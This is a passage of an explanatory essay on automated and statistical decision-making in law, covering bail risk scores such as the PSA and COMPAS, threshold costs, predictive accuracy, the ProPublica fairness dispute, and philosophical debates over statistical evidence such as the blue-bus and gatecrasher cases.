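# The limits of machine decisions without human judgement in law and public life

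## Two ways of deciding a case

Automated decision-making in law and public administration is the use of computer systems to predict what people will do, apply legal rules to them, or draft decisions about them. Judges consult these systems when setting bail, welfare offices use them to determine who gets a payment, and police forces use them to choose which streets to patrol. By 2021 most jurisdictions in the United States used statistical tools to guide decisions about release before trial, according to Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. The practice began with paper parole tables, which Illinois adopted in 1933. Supporters point to the errors, inconsistency and delay of human officials, while critics argue that somebody should look at the facts of each person's case.

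### A bail hearing

Suppose police arrest a 23-year-old and bring them before a magistrate, the judicial officer who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The defendant has no earlier charge pending. The county's record lists two missed court dates. On one of those dates the defendant was in custody in another county, but the record doesn't include the reason for the absence.

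*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. The magistrate listens to the prosecutor and the public defender, then recommends either a personal bond, which lets the person go, or a secured bond, which requires payment before release.

A magistrate who asks about the two missed court dates learns that the defendant was in custody in another county on one of them. The defendant could not have attended that day, so the absence is no evidence that they would stay away when free. That leaves one missed date, and she may release them with a telephone reminder. But the answer also reveals trouble in another county that was not in the local record, and a second magistrate might give that more weight. Both magistrates are using case-by-case judgement, which means weighing the facts and reasons of one case, including facts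 that the people who made a rule or dataset did not foresee. This works only if somebody asks. A magistrate with a long list and a few minutes for each name may see "two missed dates" and set a cash amount.

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts, that represents the chance of an outcome such as missing a court date. Here the recorded facts would be the person's age, the lack of a pending charge and the two absences. Both absences raise the score because the record lists both. Everyone with the same entries gets the same score, whichever judge hears the case. Jorgensen explains that the score shows how often the outcome occurred among people in the database who resemble this person on the chosen variables. This is statistical prediction, which means estimating what a person will do, or has done, from how often similar people did it.

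The magistrate might believe a false story if nobody calls the other county's jail, and the score might be accurate across a hundred people with this record but wrong about this person. People often conflate two other differences between the methods when arguing about them. The magistrate knows a fact that the score doesn't include, and she combines her facts in her head instead of by formula.

### Rules, standards and discretion

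The law can direct the magistrate tightly or loosely. A rule specifies in advance the facts that settle the outcome, such as a speed limit or a requirement that anyone who has missed two court dates pay cash bail. A standard leaves its application to the decider, such as "drive with reasonable care" or "release the defendant unless there is a serious risk that they will not return". Discretion is legal authority to choose among permitted outcomes. A magistrate applying the release standard might conclude that the risk is not serious, and still have discretion to choose between plain release and release under supervision.

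Rules make outcomes consistent and predictable, while standards allow for the circumstances of each case. Manchanda and colleagues trace this contrast to legal scholarship of the 1980s and 1990s and observe that the dispute over algorithms in court involves the same contrast.

The two-dates rule gives the same result in every courtroom. A defence lawyer can tell a client the result beforehand, and a magistrate who dislikes the look of the client cannot change it. But the lawmaker had to pick the decisive facts before seeing the cases. The rule uses a missed date as a proxy for unwillingness to return, which works poorly for the 23-year-old. The lawmaker could add an exception for people in custody, but later defendants may have been in hospital or never received a notice sent to an old address. Each added exception makes the rule fit more cases but also makes it longer, and an exception for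 "any other good reason" would turn it back into a standard.

Under a standard, the magistrate can consider the custody immediately, even though no one foresaw it. But two magistrates can hear the same facts and disagree, as often happened in Harris County, and the defendant cannot know in advance which one will hear the case. A standard also gives magistrates more room to act on prejudice.

Most legal systems mix the two. The US federal sentencing guidelines, for instance, use a grid. The seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal history determine the cell, much as a rule would, but the cell gives a range of months rather than a single figure.

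### Kinds of machine and the jobs they do

The computer systems in use work in quite different ways, so it is too simple to associate computers with rules and people with standards.

A fixed-rule program applies instructions written by people and does not learn from data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of eligibility for a tax credit, which a computer can determine without a forecast because it depends on hard limits for income and expenses. A program that applied the two-dates rule would also be a fixed-rule program. If it treated the 23-year-old unfairly, the fault would lie in the rule or in the programmer's translation of it.

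A risk score, by contrast, depends on what happened to other people. It may come from a tally a clerk could do by hand or from a model with thousands of variables. Either way, someone still has to decide what follows from a given score.

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read a case file and write a reasoned answer. If the file contains a letter from the defender about the custody, the model can use it even though no designer created an input field for it. The model's task also does not have to be prediction. Jorgensen separates tools that forecast how a person will behave from programs that learn from earlier case law and then decide a new case on all its evidence, and she writes that the second kind raises very different problems.

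Any of these systems can decide a case alone, with its output taking effect before an official has looked at it. It can also advise an official, who makes the decision, or draft a decision for an official to correct and sign.

An objection to one combination often does not apply to the others. The objection that a machine cannot consider a fact nobody entered is serious for a risk score that decides alone, but weaker for a language model that reads the whole file or a score that a magistrate sees just after hearing from the defence lawyer. The objection that nobody can follow the calculation applies to some machine-learned scores but not to a short tally. Objections to forecasting people's conduct do not apply to the tax-credit program. The worry that officials sign without reading applies to advice and drafts, because no official signs when a system decides alone.

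### The Illinois parole tables

*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) recounts the scandal that led to the first risk score that officials used in criminal justice. In 1926, escaping prisoners in Illinois murdered a deputy warden. Police searching the office found letters showing that the deputy warden and other officials had been selling parole, which is supervised release before the end of a sentence. The governor appointed a commission of outside experts, including the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess.

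Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three prisons, 1,000 from each. He took 21 factors, such as the type of offence, age and number of previous offences, and simply counted how many were favourable for each man. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors failed on parole, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

Illinois began using the method in 1933. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) describes the table at Joliet prison, which sorted men into nine groups with violation rates from 1½ to 76 per cent. The parole board used the rate for each man's group as advice, alongside a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's account of the job and home that awaited him, and a hearing with the man himself. Burgess warned that the figure does not serve its purpose "if it is used too mechanically". Parole officers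 also got a copy. Burgess saw their job as preventing a predicted failure from coming true, so part of the score's use was to direct help.

Burgess reported that violations at one institution were 40 per cent below what the table predicted, and still 18.8 per cent below after correcting for the board's release of lower-risk prisoners. He attributed this partly to closer supervision and more effective law enforcement generally. Without a comparison group, the figures cannot show how much the table contributed.

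Burgess's choice of factors is hard to defend today. They included race or nationality, "mental age" and social types such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well". Stevenson and Cox note that nearly all the data dated from around the time of sentencing. Only a man's punishment record in prison could show reform, although the tool was meant for deciding whether he was ready to leave. Stevenson and Cox trace the tool to eugenic criminology, the belief that inherited defects in a class of people cause most crime. Burgess's link to it is partly indirect, because although he belonged to the American Eugenics Society, his research dealt mostly with social causes. Stevenson and Cox do not think that these origins discredit present-day scores, and they add that a judge's unaided impression of who is dangerous can reflect the same assumptions.

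### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl extended the argument about parole to prediction in general. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he asked whether an expert who weighs the facts informally forecasts better than a formula built on past frequencies, when the possible outcomes are few and the facts are fixed. The formula equalled or beat the expert in all of the about 20 studies that existed by then, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In the earliest study, by Burgess, prison psychiatrists who judged the same men were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave an answer for every man.

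Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies comparing formulas with experts. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies the experts had every fact that the formula used, and more. The magistrate's extra information therefore does not necessarily make her the better forecaster.

Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition when forecasters are judged by their average scores. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people with identical records miss court. A forecaster who has only the record must give all of them the same probability, p. A common scoring method squares the difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a missed date and 0 for an appearance. The average penalty is then 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which is smallest when p is 0.2, the group's rate. An expert who raises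 some forecasts and lowers others on a hunch will do worse, unless the hunches contain information that the record lacks. The argument also holds only if the future resembles the past, and Recht warns that statistical rules can lose accuracy quickly as populations change.

Meehl knew that experts sometimes have such information. In his example, a table gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this week the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the table. The 23-year-old's custody is the same type of fact. Meehl proposed checking how often an expert has been right when saying that a case is different, and preferring the table if it has the better record.

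That demand seems fair for forecasts, but it does not cover everything a magistrate does. Meehl agreed, and considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht adds that judges and doctors often consider benefits to the person in front of them that average success rates do not include.

Predicting whether the 23-year-old will come to court is a task of Meehl's type, but it is only one part of the decision. Before the hearing, someone has to turn the record into a score and decide how high a score should keep a person in jail. Someone also has to justify applying a frequency observed in other people to this defendant. The file may not mention the custody, and a magistrate who hears about it may use it well or badly. The law may also be unclear, since a statute about "failure to appear" leaves open whether a prisoner in another county has failed to appear. The defendant may want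 to speak and to hear reasons. The same program may process thousands of other cases that month and repeat one mistake in all of them, or spare thousands of people a long wait. Over some years, its predictions can affect whom the police watch and how a neighbourhood deals with the courts. An official with the power to change the output may review it, but perhaps with very little time.

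## How a risk score is made and turned into a decision

To make a risk score, developers choose an outcome to predict, collect records of past cases, calculate how strongly each recorded fact is associated with the outcome, and round the results to points. Someone then sorts the point totals into categories and sets a threshold, the probability above which a prediction leads to an action such as detention. Developers can settle only some of these steps with data.

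### From case records to points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score that many American courts, including those in Harris County, use at bail hearings. The researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp developed it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, and finished in 2013. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), they started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about 750,000 of them. They predicted three outcomes separately: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

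The data behind the PSA exclude defendants who stayed in jail, since nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court. The PSA therefore reflects what released people did under whatever conditions judges had set, which can make its scores misleading. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Similarly, if judges release defendants who worry them only under close supervision, the records may make those defendants look safer than they would be without it.

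The records held hundreds of facts, including drug use, mental health, work and housing. The researchers kept nine, all from the current case or the criminal record. Facts from interviews with defendants did not improve the predictions.

To find the weights, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

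where p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a recorded fact, and each b is a weight that the computer picks so that the model fits the past cases as closely as possible. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of the outcome. Suppose that 20 in 100 people without a pending charge miss court, so that their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 in 100 otherwise similar people with a pending charge miss it, their odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.7.

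The researchers rounded the odds ratios to get points that an official can add up by hand. The points are an approximation, because the exact method is to add the logarithms of the odds ratios. But the share of people who failed rose with each step of the finished scales, so the points still put people in a sensible order.

The score for missed court dates is a sum of points, with a maximum of seven. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists them: one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, two for a single missed date in the past two years or four for several, and one for any older missed date. Age does not affect this score, but being under 23 adds two points to the score for a new arrest.

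Someone also has to define a missed date. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) from APPR, the organisation that supports courts using the PSA, tells officials to ignore an absence if they can confirm the person was in custody. Suppose both of the 23-year-old's missed dates were recent. An official who found the other county's jail record would give two points for them, while one who looked only at the local record would give four. If a defendant says they were in hospital, the absence still counts because officials may use only administrative records, though APPR suggests telling the judge about the hospital stay. An absence also counts if no record shows that the summons arrived.

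COMPAS is a commercial score from Northpointe, now called Equivant. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018), the score runs from 1 to 10 and is based on the answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from records. The questions cover criminal history, substance use, family, work or education, and living situation, according to the R Street Institute (2023), but the company keeps the specifics secret. Some are about attitudes, such as whether the defendant agrees that beating people up can be necessary to send a message. Wang and colleagues point out that defendants can easily adapt their answers.

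Despite its length, COMPAS seems to work much like the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these tools in *Man and Machine*. They report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest an additive model, in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and that most tools in use are simple models of this type. They could identify only one tool that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This is possibly because the tools use only a few facts, such as age and past offences, which leaves little for a complicated model to discover. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple model with two facts predicted nearly as well as COMPAS. If COMPAS is hard to inspect, the main reason is probably commercial secrecy rather than complicated mathematics.

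### From points to a decision

In this invented example, a county's risk score gives 2 points for being under 25 and 2 for each missed court date. A 23-year-old defendant with two missed dates has 6 points. Of the people with 6 points whom the county released in the past, 35 in 100 missed court, so it estimates this defendant's probability of missing court, p, as 0.35.

The magistrate still has to decide whether 0.35 is high enough to justify detention. She can make two kinds of mistake. If she detains someone who would have appeared (a false positive), that person loses days of freedom and perhaps a job. If she releases someone who then misses court (a false negative), the court wastes a hearing and the police may have to look for the person. C1 is the harm from a false positive, and C2 is the harm from a false negative.

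If she detains the defendant, the probability that she is making a mistake is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C1. If she releases the defendant, the expected cost is pC2. Detention has the lower expected cost when

pC2 > (1 − p)C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose the county considers a missed hearing twice as bad as a needless detention, so that C1 = 1 and C2 = 2. The threshold is then about 0.33, and the magistrate detains the defendant. If the county considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she releases the same defendant with the same record and forecast.

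Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive an equivalent rule differently in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They count each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and each detention as a loss of c. They then show that detaining exactly those people whose risk exceeds c gives the greatest net benefit. Their calculation uses the same c for everyone, although one defendant might lose a weekend in jail and another might lose a home. They accept that a court could in principle use a different value for each person, but note that these values are often hard to estimate.

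Data cannot settle the ratio between C1 and C2. Researchers can count lost wages and wasted hearings, but they cannot measure how many missed hearings would justify jailing someone who would have come to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the threshold a normative choice. Estimates of the ratio vary widely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites figures for reoffending under which a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those two ratios give thresholds of about 28 and 6 per cent. In the PSA developers' data, 10 per cent of people in the lowest category for new arrests were arrested again, so a court that used the ratio of 15 for that outcome would detain everybody.

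A mistake in the record can matter as much as the choice of threshold. If the county doesn't count the court date that the 23-year-old missed while in custody, the score falls to 4. If 22 in 100 released people with that score missed court, the magistrate would release the defendant at either threshold.

The formula also assumes the magistrate has only two options. Suppose a telephone reminder would cut this defendant's chance of missing court from 35 to 25 per cent. She could then release the defendant with a reminder even if the threshold were 0.33. The score does not measure this effect, because the developers fitted it to predict who misses court, not who responds to a reminder. Wang and colleagues consider this gap between predicting and intervening a basic flaw. The decision can also change the outcome, and they cite evidence that higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

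Courts usually have more than one threshold. The PSA converts the points for missed court dates and the points for new arrests to separate scales from 1 to 6, and the points for violence to a yes-or-no flag. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each area must then write a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches the scores to conditions of release.

The risk categories can sound more alarming than the rates behind them. In the development data, 10 per cent of people with the lowest score for missing court failed to appear, compared with 40 per cent of people with the highest, so most people even in the riskiest category came to court. In the highest category for violence, 11 per cent were later arrested for a violent offence.

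A county that writes such a table also decides how bad a missed hearing is compared with a needless detention, whether or not it realises this. The rate of missed court was 31 per cent at a score of 4 and 35 per cent at a score of 5. Suppose a county detained everyone with a 5 or a 6, and no one else, only to prevent missed hearings. Its threshold for detention would lie between 31 and 35 per cent, so it would be treating a missed hearing as about twice as bad as a needless detention.

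That calculation works only if the county's defendants behave like the people in the original data. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data. The same score then means a much lower risk, and officials who keep the original thresholds detain too many people.

### How well the scores predict

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a score. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5 in 100 people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Most researchers report the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender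 has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender scored higher than everyone who did not reoffend. With an AUC of 0.7, the reoffender has the higher score in about 70 of every 100 such pairs.

A score is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones, so that about 35 of every 100 people with an estimate of 35 per cent miss court. A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If the county in the example doubled all its estimates, the order of the defendants would not change and neither would the AUC. But the 23-year-old's estimate would rise to 70 per cent, which is above both thresholds. The threshold formula works only with a calibrated probability, so a court cannot tell from the AUC alone whether it is detaining the right people.

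*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of tools that courts use at sentencing. AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool.

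Desmarais and colleagues call their results "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues describe theirs as poor to moderate. The ranges overlap so much that the two groups seem to differ more in their standards than in their findings. Fazel and colleagues avoided fixed labels for individual AUCs because researchers do not agree on where one label should end and the next begin.

Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration. Both examined the Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out perfect calibration. Fazel and colleagues also judged 14 of the 16 larger studies to have a high risk of bias. Small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, typically reported better results for the tools.

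The PSA has had more testing than most tools. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports that researchers checked it on another 500,000 cases from a different mix of jurisdictions. But a large national sample cannot show that a score of 5 means the same thing in a particular county. To find out, a county would have to compare the predictions with what its own released defendants do, as APPR recommends.

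Overall, the studies give good reason to think these scores rank people better than chance. They give much less reason to trust a particular percentage, which a magistrate needs to apply a threshold.

### Why rearrest is a flawed measure of offending

Researchers cannot observe every crime, so most of them measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. The PSA's measure is any arrest or citation for an offence that could lead to jail, with or without a conviction. It therefore counts innocent people whom the police arrest by mistake as having reoffended, and misses people who commit new crimes without being caught.

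The problem is worse because the errors fall unevenly. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 30 of every 100 released people commit a new offence. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a fifth in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 15 and 6 per cent. If developers fit a score to these records, and its inputs include facts that are more common in the first neighbourhood, such as earlier arrests, people from there will tend to get higher scores. Testing the score's AUC or calibration would not expose the mistake, because the test would use the same arrest records.

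Wang and colleagues argue that rearrest is likely to be systematically biased against Black people in the United States, partly because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. The size of the bias probably depends on the offence, because police mostly find drug possession by looking for it, whereas victims report many robberies.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because courts record these whether or not the police are active in the area. But under the PSA's definition, a person has failed to appear if they miss at least one hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Someone who forgot one hearing and came to the next five is recorded the same way as someone who fled the state, even though a law that allows detention to prevent flight is meant only for the second person.

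### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about risk scores began in 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among people who were not arrested again, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score (5 to 10), compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

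Northpointe replied that a warning was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Among defendants with a warning, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. All of these figures come from the same data, and they do not contradict each other. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Two hypothetical groups, each of 1,000 people, have base rates of reoffending of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend get a warning, and 60 per cent of warnings are correct.

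| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders who got a warning | 300 | 120 |
| All warnings | 500 | 200 |
| False warnings | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who got a warning. It is 200 out of 500 (40%) in group A and 80 out of 800 (10%) in group B. A non-reoffender is therefore four times as likely to get a warning in group A, although the score is equally reliable in both groups by the other two measures. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more warnings, including more false ones. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them get false warnings.

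Chouldechova gives the general formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is now the base rate, PPV is the share of warnings that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who did not get a warning. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR. This follows from the arithmetic, so a better algorithm could not avoid it unless it made no errors.

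In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Across all defendants, COMPAS gave a warning to about 63 per cent of reoffenders, and about 61 per cent of its warnings were correct. If both of these figures had been the same for each group, the formula would give false positive rates of roughly 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates. The rest comes from differences between the groups in those two figures, including the larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders who had received a warning.

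ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the mistake and puts the overall two-year reoffending rate at 36.2 per cent instead of 45.1 per cent. The correction lowers the share of warnings that were correct but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

People still disagree about which measure shows whether a score is fair. The Royal Statistical Society argues that ProPublica looked at the problem backwards, because a judge knows the score and wants to predict what the defendant will do. On this view, the relevant test is whether people with the same score reoffend equally often. The society compares this with predicting death from a dangerous medical condition. Suppose that, for both sexes, 95 per cent of people with the condition die within a year and 5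 per cent of people without it do. If the condition is more common in men, a larger share of the men who died will have had it, but nobody would conclude that the prediction was unfair to men.

ProPublica answered Northpointe by taking the defendants' point of view, especially that of people who were scored as high risk and never reoffended. It would be cruel to tell such a person that high-risk scores were correct equally often for Black and white defendants.

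The medical comparison is also incomplete, because doctors use a prediction of death to help the patient, whereas a magistrate may use a warning to jail the defendant. Chouldechova's analysis of unequal harm similarly covers cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty, but she notes that some agencies use scores to decide who gets help.

The society's argument also depends on arrest records reflecting offending equally well for both groups. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, then equal rearrest rates at a given score would mean that Black defendants reoffend less often than white defendants with that score. The score would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and the society's test would not detect it.

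A court could equalise the false positive rates by using different thresholds for Black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. They show that the policy with the greatest immediate benefit to public safety, given the costs of detention, uses a single threshold for everyone. In the Broward County data, they found that using separate thresholds to meet such fairness measures could substantially reduce public safety. Separate thresholds also mean that two people with the same estimated risk can be treated differently because of their race.

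Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that clashes of this kind usually come from unstated assumptions about what the decision is for and where the unfairness comes from, and that seems right here. If the groups' recorded rates differ only because of policing, a higher threshold for the group that police watch more closely corrects a measurement error. If the groups actually offend at different rates, the same policy treats equal risks unequally. Both causes are probably at work, and arrest records alone cannot show how much each contributes.

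Sex matters as well as race. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women with a high score. By the Royal Statistical Society's test, the score was therefore unfair to women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Who makes the moral choices

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about the person based on that prediction. They examined eight uses, including pretrial scores, hiring and lending, and found at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in every use. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise.

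Choosing to predict arrests instead of violent crimes, or to detain people at a predicted risk of 33 per cent instead of 50, is a moral decision. If a county sets the threshold at one third, then among the people detained just above it, two would have come to court for every one who would not. A legislature that proposed this openly would have to defend it, but when the choice is built into software, it can look like a factual finding. Wang and colleagues argue that an agency that buys such a system often hands policy decisions to the developer without realising it.

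This objection applies more strongly to COMPAS than to the PSA. Anyone can read the PSA's points, and local officials write the table that turns scores into conditions. Wang and colleagues accept that their criticisms are weaker for systems that fit their definition less closely, for instance when the model is very simple or a judge treats the score as one factor among several. But even a public table may not show the cost ratio behind it, and most readers would not think to work it out.

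The main reply is that judges make the same choices without stating them. Every magistrate who decides bail has to trade needless detentions against missed hearings and new crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret differences in leniency between judges partly in this way: stricter judges accept more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives. A magistrate does not have to announce her ratio, and she may not know it herself. The magistrate in the next courtroom may use a different one. Removing the score would leave these choices in place and make them harder to see. (Whether judges also predict less accurately than scores is a separate question.)

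Wang and colleagues agree that formal systems can make discrimination more apparent. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, ProPublica could count the errors only because each defendant had a recorded score. But Wang and colleagues think human decision-making has an advantage because people can keep arguing about bias and values while they decide, whereas a system applies one idea of fairness to everyone as if the argument were over.

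The reply works against the view that judges avoid these moral choices, but it is a much weaker defence of a secret score, because its whole appeal is that people can inspect a written threshold. The reply supports publishing the outcome, the points and the cost ratio, and letting an accountable body set the ratio.

Publication would not answer the objection that a good prediction may lead to a bad decision. Wang and colleagues suggest helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted absence. A county could use the same score for this, much as Burgess wanted parole officers to use his tables. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary phone call instead of a week in jail. With C1 that small, the threshold would be so low that the county might as well call every defendant.

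## Whether facts about other people can justify a decision about one person

Even if a county's risk score is accurate and its threshold is reasonable, the 23-year-old defendant can object that the 35 per cent estimate describes other people. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this objection for decades, mostly using cases in which a court has to decide what somebody did.

### The prison yard and the blue bus

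In a standard example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine attack a guard and one refrains, but no evidence shows which one. Prosecutors charge one of the prisoners, Jones. The probability that he took part is 99 per cent, but most philosophers who write about the example think a court should not convict him.

In another example, a bus injures a pedestrian who cannot identify it. The Blue Bus Company runs 90 per cent of the buses in the area. Most writers on the subject think that the pedestrian should lose a case against the company if there is no other evidence, even though 90 per cent seems to exceed the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

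*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two kinds of evidence that a Blue Bus company bus caused harm. The first is a witness who identifies the bus as Blue Bus's, and who is right about 70 per cent of the time when she does so. Courts readily hold the company liable on her testimony. The second is the fact that the company runs 70 per cent of the buses. Courts typically refuse to hold it liable on that evidence alone, although the chance of a mistake is 30 per cent in both cases. A court that also refused to rely on a 90 per cent market share would reject evidence more accurate than the witness's testimony.

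Philosophers call this the proof paradox. The market share is bare statistical evidence, because it gives only a base rate. The witness's report is individualised evidence, which is thought to be about this party's own conduct and not only about its group.

Courts are less consistent than the examples suggest. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) contrasts two American cases. In *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber Company* (1969), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a company that had supplied 75 to 80 per cent of the tyres sold at a particular shop. In *Kramer v. Weedhopper of Utah* (1986), an Illinois court let a claim go ahead against a company that had supplied 90 per cent of a manufacturer's bolts.

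A risk score is like the market share because it measures how often an outcome occurred among similar people. If it is wrong to decide a case on statistics alone, it may also be wrong to jail a defendant because of a score.

### Does the event have to cause the evidence?

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposed that individualised evidence has the right causal connection to the event. The witness's testimony that the bus was blue was caused by a blue bus hitting the pedestrian. The accident did not cause the company's market share, so a court that relies on it can be right only by luck.

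Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, tests this idea with a story about a rodeo. Hannah climbs the fence without paying, and people in the ticket queue copy her. The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats but only 300 paid admissions. They pick Hannah at random and sue her, and their only evidence is those figures and a photograph of her in the stands. Hannah's act caused the statistic, so the evidence against her is individualised by Thomson's test, even though the court knows no more about her than about anyone else in the stands.

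The causal test also handles honest mistakes badly. If Hannah had paid and not climbed the fence, her climbing it could not have caused a witness to say she did. Under the test, a sincere witness who mistook someone else for her would have provided no individualised evidence, and a court that believed the witness would have broken the rules of proof. Yet courts sometimes reach wrong verdicts on strong evidence without doing anything improper.

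### Would the court have noticed if the claim were false?

Enoch and colleagues focus on whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not hold it if it were false.

A lottery illustrates the problem. Someone holds a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. After the draw, but before hearing the result, they do not know that the ticket has lost, even though it almost certainly has. Someone else checks the numbers in a newspaper and sees that the ticket lost. The chance that the paper made a mistake and the ticket won is also one in a million, yet most people would say that the newspaper reader does know. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers, but the odds of the lottery would have been the same.

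The bus example works in the same way. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, the witness probably would not have said it was blue. But the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same, so a court relying on that share would still have held the company liable.

Blome-Tillmann replies with another gatecrasher case. Sarah walks to the pub every Saturday to watch the game. One week she sees people sneaking into the stadium and joins them. A security camera photographs her inside, and 70 per cent of the crowd had not paid. If Sarah had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. A verdict against her is therefore sensitive, even though the evidence against her is no stronger than it would be against anyone else in the crowd. Blome-Tillmann adds that a false verdict can never be sensitive, so this account has the same problem with honest mistakes as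 Thomson's.

Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity picks out something important in enough central cases. Blome-Tillmann doubts that this helps, because Sarah's case seems as central as the original. That objection is persuasive, since it would be odd if a court had to investigate Sarah's Saturday habits to decide whether a statistic about the crowd counted against her.

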